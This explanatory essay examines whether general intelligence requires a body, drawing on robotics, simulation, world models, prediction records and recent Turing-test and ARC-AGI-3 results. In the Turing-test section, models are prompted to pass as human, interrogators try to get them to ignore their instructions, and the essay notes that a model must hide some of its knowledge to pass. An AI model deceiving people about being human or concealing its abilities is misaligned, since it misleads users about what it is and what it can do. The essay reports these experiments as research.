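In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. The pattern still held in 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion but no robot could have set up the board in an ordinary living room.

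Moravec explained this by evolution. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so these skills are highly refined and feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is recent, so we aren't very good at it and find it hard.

The paradox is a rule of thumb with exceptions. For instance, the children's story that Charniak's program could not handle was easy for people and involved no physical skill. A simpler explanation for the recent gap between chatbots and robots is that people have written down trillions of words but have hardly ever recorded the forces in their fingers.

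People sometimes cite Moravec's paradox as a reason to think AI needs a body. Moravec believed that human reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", works only because much older skills of sensing and moving support it. This is a version of the dependence claim. But if machines can reason well while they still move badly, the paradox counts against the necessity claim, because they would be reasoning without the skills that support reasoning in humans.

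### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Cog's builders started with a body and hoped to reach language. Many robot developers now do the reverse. They take a model that has already learned from text and images and train it to move a robot. The result is a vision-language-action model, which works roughly like this:

1. Cameras on the robot take pictures, and a neural network turns small patches of each picture into lists of numbers.
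2. The model turns an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink" into lists of numbers of the same kind.
3. It processes the pictures and the words together.
4. It produces numbers that say how the arm and gripper should move next.
5. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, describe two common ways of doing step 4. In the first, the model predicts movements one piece at a time, as a chatbot predicts words. For example, Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and treated every step as a kind of word. If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres either way, each step is

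10 cm / 256 ≈ 0.4 mm

In the second, called diffusion, the model starts with random numbers and refines them into a short, smooth movement.

Developers usually train the model on demonstrations in which a person controls the robot. If the person moved the gripper 2 centimetres to the left when the mug was in a certain place, training makes the model more likely to do the same. In some other systems, a language model writes a plan and separate programs control the movements.

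A robot has to react quickly, which limits the size of the model that controls it. Wang and Sun mention two models that their developers kept below 5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the largest chatbots have. They also say that most systems take in a whole instruction before acting, so they cope badly when someone changes their mind halfway.

### Other people's kitchens

A fair test of a robot uses rooms and objects it didn't train on. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in homes that were new to it, on chores such as putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a basket. The company had trained the model partly on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in around 100 homes. In the company's tests, it did almost as well as a version that had trained in the test homes.

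That is a large advance over robots that worked only in their own laboratory. The company also reported that the robot failed with unfamiliar drawer handles, that its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was wiping, and that it could stray from its task and open and close the same drawer several times.

Tests by outsiders have had less favorable results. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of an earlier Physical Intelligence model on their own robot. On average, the model completed about 42% of a task. It had no memory of what it had just done, so it could stop halfway and stay there.

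In a competition at the end of 2025, AI systems attempted 50 long household tasks in a detailed simulation, with thousands of human demonstrations to learn from. The winning team built its entry on π0.5 and scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

Wang and Sun explain why results like these can look both good and bad. On their scale, a level 1 robot does one kind of task reliably, a level 2 robot can break an instruction into simpler actions, and a level 5 robot can do whatever people need in daily life. In 2025 they placed the field between levels 1 and 2. One model they discuss could grasp objects in changing light and against new backgrounds, but could do nothing else. They thought π0.5 had mostly learned to cope with new places, and much less with new kinds of task.

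Most of these failures involve perception, memory and control in particular systems. They show that the robots of 2025 were far from passing Wozniak's coffee test, but they give no reason to think that a computer cannot control a body competently.

### Brooks on touch

Some companies hope to teach robots dexterity by showing them large amounts of video. Brooks (2025), in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, thinks they will waste their money. He names Figure, an American company that planned to train its humanoids on first-person video of people at home, and Tesla, whose workers wore helmets and backpacks with cameras while folding T-shirts.

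His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Learning from large amounts of data has succeeded in recognising speech, labelling images and producing language.
2. In each case, engineers first put the data into a form that suits human hearing, sight or writing.
3. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch.
4. Nobody has a good way to record, store or replay touch.
5. So video of hands leaves out information that a robot would need to become dexterous.

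Brooks supports the third step with films from the laboratory of the Swedish scientist Roland Johansson. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When she tries again with numbed fingertips, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table and needs about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip.

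The films show that touch matters to someone who has always used it, but they don't rule out that a learner without touch could find a substitute. A reader of the essay brought up Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch. Brooks replied that she lives a remarkably independent life and works as a law clerk, but her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing.

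Brooks uses her case to show that touch matters for manual work, and he is probably right. But her work as a law clerk is the kind that most definitions of AGI are about. So people can apparently do such work without touch, which Helen Keller's case left open. A robot's lack of dexterity therefore doesn't by itself show that it lacks general intelligence.

Another reader pointed out that sceptics had said much the same about language. Brooks accepts that LLMs succeeded without experience of what words describe and says this surprised him too. But a difference between text and video helps his case. Writers try to include what a reader needs, whereas someone who films herself folding a shirt isn't trying to convey how hard she pinches it.

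Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most systems learn which action to take based on current sensor readings. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, as when someone feels for keys at the bottom of a bag.

Later demonstrations partly support him. In October 2025, a month after the essay, Figure announced a humanoid with touch sensors in its fingertips. In January 2026 it showed the robot unscrewing a bottle cap and picking out single pills. These were the company's own demonstrations, and a video of a success doesn't show how many attempts failed. Still, the demonstrations suggest that Figure wasn't relying on sight alone.

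Physical Intelligence provided some contrary evidence. In December 2025 the company reported that its robots had done the hardest task in three of the five events in a set of challenges Brooks had recommended. His colleague Benjie Holson had devised the challenges, all easy for an eight-year-old. The robots could use a key and wash a greasy pan, with simple grippers and apparently no touch sensors. After training on each task, they succeeded on about half of their attempts. But people had taught them by controlling them directly, so this didn't test learning from video of human hands.

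Brooks has a separate worry about safety. If engineers make a robot s times as large in every direction, its mass grows by s³. A robot twice as tall therefore has eight times the mass, and Brooks reckons that its motors must supply about eight times the energy. When it falls over, the figure is worse, because the extra mass also falls from twice the height:

2³ × 2 = 16

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. Keeping that distance would be inconvenient in a kitchen, and more so when raising a robot in a family.

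### Practising in a simulated body

Simulated robots can fall over without hurting anyone, and thousands of them can practise at once. But in 2007 Pfeifer and colleagues preferred real robots, partly because simulators could not accurately reproduce how a body interacts with sand or water.

Engineers have since found that they don't always need an accurate simulator. In 2020 researchers at ETH Zurich trained a four-legged robot in a simulation that contained only hard ground. The real robot then walked through mud, snow and running water. Engineers commonly vary the simulated friction, weights and delays at random during training, so that real conditions fall within the range the robot was trained on.

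In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The real hand could then solve the cube about 60% of the time from an easier scramble and 20% from the hardest. The hand did not rely on touch, and sensors inside the cube measured how far the faces had turned. This supports the readers who told Brooks that a robot might use other information instead, though few objects in a kitchen contain such sensors.

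Developers can now also generate virtual worlds for AI agents to practise in. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) creates a scene from a written description and keeps it consistent for a few minutes while someone moves around in it. The company's agent SIMA 2 follows instructions in video games and can act in worlds generated by Genie 3. An earlier version of SIMA completed 31% of its tasks in games, compared with 71% for people, and SIMA 2 roughly doubled the earlier version's success rate.

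An agent trained in a world generated by a model also learns the model's mistakes. If the model lets a cup pass through a table, the agent may come to rely on that. In 2025 an agent called Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft inside a model made from recordings, without playing the real game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, after learning from recordings alone, but it succeeded in only 0.7% of its attempts at the real game.

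Some researchers never thought a physical body was needed. In the early 1990s the American computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots*, arguing that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, since an agent can act in a real software environment, such as an operating system or a database. Experiments there cost less and need less expertise. Ma and Narayanan's agent that earns money online is a later version of the same idea.

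Whether a simulated body counts depends on why one thinks a body matters. If it matters because a learner has to act and see what happens, a simulated body is enough, and the robot in the snow shows that what is learned in simulation can hold in the real world. If it matters because a living thing can be hurt or die, neither a simulation that someone can restart nor a robot that someone can repair is enough.

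### Two large bets

LeCun, who compared the data a child takes in with the data used to train an LLM, left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris. The company raised about a billion dollars in March 2026. It is developing world models, which predict how a situation will change and how an action would affect it. LeCun doubts that a system trained mainly on text can learn enough about the physical world to plan well.

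A model that tried to predict every pixel of a video would waste effort on details such as the flutter of each leaf. LeCun's method has the model turn a picture into a more abstract summary and predict the next summary. Suppose z is the summary of what the camera sees now, and z* is the summary of a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate. For a series of actions a, the model predicts a later summary P(z, a). The robot looks for the actions that make

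|P(z, a) − z*|

as small as possible, carries out the first one, looks again and makes a new plan.

LeCun's former colleagues at Meta tested this in June 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of data from robot arms. In laboratories absent from the training data, robot arms controlled by the model picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. The model took about 16 seconds to plan each action and was sensitive to the camera's position.

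The model trained for far longer on video than on a robot's actions, though this approach is often described as a bet on embodiment. If it succeeds, it will show that models learn things from video that they don't learn from text, but not that a learner needs its own body.

*China's Embodied AI* (December 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, says that many scientists and companies in the United States and Europe regard language models and their extensions as the best route to AGI. In China, there is wider support for developing intelligence through interaction between body, brain and environment, where the body can be virtual. China's national and local governments have supported this approach by backing large innovation centres in coastal cities and provinces, with links to leading universities and technology companies.

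CSET thinks China is pursuing AGI and economic growth at the same time, and it advises the United States to watch this work, check its claims and consider routes to AGI beyond larger language models. That seems a sensible precaution. But a country with many factories and an ageing population has good reasons to want robots even if they never become generally intelligent, so government support is weak evidence about whether intelligence needs a body. In November 2025, when more than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoids, China's planning agency warned of a bubble.

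Chinese companies haven't given up on language models either. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *Humanoids have bodies. They still need brains* (2026) describes hundreds of humanoids boxing, making lattes and doing laundry at a conference in Shanghai in July. That same week, a new language model from the Chinese company Moonshot attracted attention online.

### Whether a body has helped anything to think

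Machines can clearly have bodies in the engineer's sense. They can also have bodies that affect how they process information, which is closer to what philosophers mean. For example, a soft hand needs a simpler controller than a stiff one, and a robot's actions change what it senses next. The irreproducibility claim is therefore false for these kinds of body, even though they are still clumsy. The claim remains open for a body that produces and maintains itself. None of these robots has such a body, so Froese and Ziemke could still say that nothing matters to any of them.

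It is harder to find a system whose body improved its other abilities. So far, learning from text and images has mostly helped robots handle objects, rather than the reverse. Google DeepMind built RT-2 from a model trained on text and images from the web, and it succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier robot model without that training.

In 2023, Google had tested something closer to the reverse with PaLM-E, which it trained on text, images and robot data together. The training did not make the models better at language. The smallest version lost most of its ability to generate language, while the largest lost only about 4%. Robot data made up less than a tenth of the mixture, so the images may have caused much of the loss.

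Wang and Sun write that people widely recognise embodied AI as either an essential path to AGI or part of its definition, but they decline to examine the relationship further. Much of the field seems to have done the same. A direct test would give one copy of a model a year of experience in a robot and another copy an equal amount of other training, then compare how well they handle contracts, budgets and customer complaints. Robot companies have little reason to pay for this test because their customers want robots for physical chores such as folding laundry.

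## Have systems without bodies passed the limits that were predicted?

Both sides of this dispute have made predictions that people can now check. In 1957 Herbert Simon said there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create", and he expected a computer to be the world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared such forecasts with what programs had done. The chess program Simon helped write had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. A reviewer had claimed that another program found a geometry proof the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

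Dreyfus was right about the optimists of his day, but he and later sceptics made predictions too.

| Who and when | Prediction, with any conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | By about 2000, an average judge will have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes | Too early. Language models managed it by 2025. |
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | Within ten years a computer will be chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition" | Too early. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. |
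| Herbert Simon, 1957 | Within ten years a computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Too early. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins problem, an open question in algebra. |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Progress on the harder kinds of game and pattern recognition "must await computers of an entirely different sort" | Wrong. Digital computers have matched or beaten people at both. |
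| Dreyfus, 1992 | A database of handwritten facts will not give computers common sense | Right |
| Collins, 2008 | No machine will pass a well-designed Turing test until somebody embeds it in social life | Wrong, unless training on people's writing and ratings counts as social life |
| Landgrebe and Smith, 2019 | No computer will master open-ended conversation, though it may manage narrow subjects | Wrong for chats of up to 15 minutes |
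| Fjelland, 2020 | Computers cannot reason about causes as people do, because they are not in the world | Wrong for many tests of causal reasoning |
| Denning, 2026 | Larger language models will not "demonstrate machine thought indistinguishable from human thought" | Models had already passed as human in 2025, but Denning means thought and not imitation |

Most of the optimists in the table got the date wrong. A forecast with a deadline is refuted if the deadline passes and nothing has happened, but no amount of time can confirm that something will never happen. The sceptics' surviving predictions have therefore not been confirmed, although they have not been refuted either.

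Dreyfus's best-known remark, that no program could yet play even amateur chess, was accurate in 1965, though people often remember him as saying that computers would never play good chess. He did go further in the same paper. He thought the harder kinds of problem needed human ways of processing information that no digital computer has, and Papert describes him as explaining why machines can play draughts but not chess.

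Deep Blue won mainly by examining about 200 million positions a second, which no human player does, and it didn't depend on a neural network. In 2015, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a vision model did better than the estimated human level at classifying objects. Neural networks run as programs on ordinary digital chips, though one could say they are the different sort of computer Dreyfus had in mind, since the brain inspired them.

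### The Turing test of 2025

*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's 70% figure was a forecast, not the pass mark for his game. A machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell it from the person.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports about 1,000 games played by 126 students in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a human and a language model on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Jones and Bergen released their first results in 2025.

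The researchers gave some models only some background information and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. They told others to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

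| System | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

If interrogators had been guessing, they would have chosen GPT-4.5 with its persona in about half of its 254 games. The standard deviation, a measure of how much that number varies by chance, would be

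√254 / 2 ≈ 8 games

The judges picked the machine as the human in 185 of 254 games. If they simply couldn't tell the two apart, they would have picked it in about half, so they found it more convincing than the real people.

The interrogators could tell ELIZA from a person, so they were paying at least some attention. But they mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They did best when they typed something strange or tried to make the model ignore its instructions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can imitate answers about love or the feel of the wind because people have written so much about them.

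This counts against the prediction that questions about bodily experience would expose a machine. Specialists may be better at asking such questions. In a Turing test among rock climbers, Otto Segersven and Ilkka Arminen found that a model got the facts and slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

The test is also a poor measure of intelligence. Interrogators tended to be right when they judged a witness human because it didn't know something, so a model that knows too much has to hide some of its knowledge to pass. Turing anticipated this in his paper, where a witness asked for a sonnet replies that it could never write poetry. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems. He adds that the models could seem human but were less good at working out how without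 instructions.

### Passing as a Finn

A critic who thinks intelligence depends on culture might expect a model to do worse outside English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*) expected this too, and published their prediction before running a Turing test in Finnish. There is much less Finnish than English to train on, and spoken Finnish differs a good deal from written Finnish. In earlier research, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

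This time the model, ChatGPT 5.2, wrote its own instructions for playing a Finn. The researchers added only that its answers should be about as long as the human's. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and three were undecided. The researchers scored the result as

(17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

where 0 means that judges did no better than chance and 1 means that all of them were right.

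With so few judges, the true score could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.36, so the experiment could have missed a moderate ability to spot the model. In 23 rounds the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only two. Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier games, where one person tried to pass as a member of another group.

The model had never lived in Finland, so a system can answer a few questions like a member of a culture without having lived in it. But the judges were also misled by their beliefs about what AI could do, and they might learn to ask better questions.

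### Games without instructions

Conversation mostly covers things people have written about before, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can cope with something new. The player gets a small turn-based game without instructions and has to try actions, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. The games require only basic knowledge, such as an understanding of objects, and people can solve all of them.

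The games bear on Fjelland's prediction because a player has to learn what causes what by acting. Models had already done well on written questions about causes. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could identify which of two things caused the other in 97% of cases. But GPT-4 could have read many of the answers, such as that altitude affects temperature, while the rules of an unfamiliar game are much harder to look up.

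OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test used the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes each game to the model and sends back its moves. Under this harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% under the same harness.

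Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the same harness, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for Sol. Much of the apparent failure to learn therefore probably came from the model losing track of what it had already worked out.

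The foundation had expected even a successful AI to need more actions than people, because it would have to explore more. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the human standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels.

Astra had neither a physical body nor a childhood, and it learned how these games worked by acting in them. That counts against the claim that a system needs either one to learn in any new situation. Fjelland could answer that Astra acted in a world, although a very small one. In one game, Astra noted where its character stood, that it was facing west and that it was carrying nothing. If a game character counts as a body, the result supports the idea that acting helps, but a body is then very easy to provide.

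ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, which a new nurse cannot count on at work. The developers may also have trained the model on ARC Prize's public games, which resemble the ones used for the score.

### Does it understand what it says?

One reply to these results is that a system can perform well without understanding. Denning writes in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* that language models "only manipulate words" and cannot know what the words mean.

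The philosopher Ned Block gave a clear version of this reply in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. It answers each message by looking up a stored response, so it could pass a Turing test without any intelligence of its own.

Block's machine shows that behaviour alone does not prove intelligence, but current models can't work that way. Suppose an interrogator has 1,000 sensible things to say at each of eight turns. The machine would need replies for

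1,000⁸ = 10²⁴ conversations

The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion adjustable numbers, or about 4 × 10¹¹. That is far too few to store such a list of replies, so the model must produce many of its replies by some more general method. This doesn't settle whether that method amounts to understanding. Segersven and Henttonen say that the surface mimicry objection underestimates how much competence a fluent conversation takes.

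The reply that a machine can succeed without understanding works for a philosopher like Searle, whose argument allowed from the start that a machine might answer perfectly. The reply doesn't work for someone who predicted that a machine would fail at a task because it lacks understanding. If the machine succeeds, either it understands enough or the task didn't require understanding, and either one counts against the prediction.

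No conversation could confirm or refute Denning's prediction, because it is about thought indistinguishable from human thought. Turing proposed his game to avoid this kind of dispute.

Optimists can also read too much into performance. Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* summarises a case that AGI has already arrived, based partly on the Turing test and gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a system could do well at both and still be unable to run an office for a week. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets*, from Brown University's robotics researchers, argues that fluent language leaves out something central to intelligence.

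### Robots and house cats

A second reply is that tests on screens don't cover what bodies are for. In a public exchange in July 2026, a commentator named Wilson said that AI already beats most people at problems they can solve on paper. LeCun, who has argued for years that AI lacks a cat's understanding of the physical world, answered by pointing to robots and house cats.

Both could be right. A cat can judge a jump to the top of a wardrobe but can't fill in a tax form. LeCun's reply is good if AGI includes physical tasks, or if the claim is that AI has matched everything intelligent animals do. But it doesn't answer a claim about problems on paper unless he can show that lacking a cat's abilities makes a system worse at some of those problems, such as planning how to move a piano.

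Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, make a different argument, about what it would take to convince people. In outline:

1. There is no agreed test for AGI, so whether a system has reached it depends on the judgement of experts.
2. Beating people at chess did not convince them, and neither did the broad knowledge of language models.
3. Written tests of common sense leave out much of what makes real situations difficult.
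4. So the most convincing demonstration would be a robot that handles a wide range of everyday tasks in the real world for a long time.

Their best example is the question "Can I eat this banana?" The answer depends on whether the banana is ripe, belongs to someone else or is made of wax, and whether the person has an allergy. A robot in a kitchen would have to notice the details that matter, which a written test usually has to mention.

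This is a good reason to test robots, but it doesn't show that a system without a body would lack general intelligence. People became convinced of Stephen Hawking's intelligence through what he said and wrote, long after he had lost the ability to make a cup of tea. People know much less about machines than about human minds, which justifies asking for more evidence from a machine, but that evidence could be a year of competent office work. A robot could also fail in the kitchen because of clumsy fingers rather than a lack of intelligence.

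Tan and Jaiswal also claim that AGI needs a body to emerge, because even an abstract plan must respect physical limits such as headroom and the load a floor can bear. But an architect can account for both from a desk, using other people's measurements. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment also includes virtual environments, so it's unclear why a system would need a physical body to meet it. They could say that a virtual body is enough to develop AGI but not to prove it to sceptics.

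### Brilliant and unreliable

A third reply is that AI systems still make basic mistakes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called them "very jagged" in an interview reported by R&D World in 2026. He said they were superhuman at many tasks but struggled with some very basic ones. In the same article, Gary Marcus argued that systems often have trouble with things unlike their training data, as he has warned since 1998.

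Small failure rates matter more in long jobs. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time and a job has 100 steps. If one uncorrected mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

With 99.9% reliability per step, the chance rises to about 90%. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and fix them. A system that can do the same needs less accuracy at each step.

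Unreliability is a serious objection to calling present systems AGI, since an employer needs someone who can do the whole job. But unreliability supports a barrier argument only if the missing body, childhood or culture causes the mistakes. Marcus doesn't blame any of these. He thinks the mind has different parts that work in different ways, and he recommends combining several kinds of AI instead of relying on one. Brockman describes an engineer who found that one version of a model could not handle difficult systems programming but a later version, also without a body, could.
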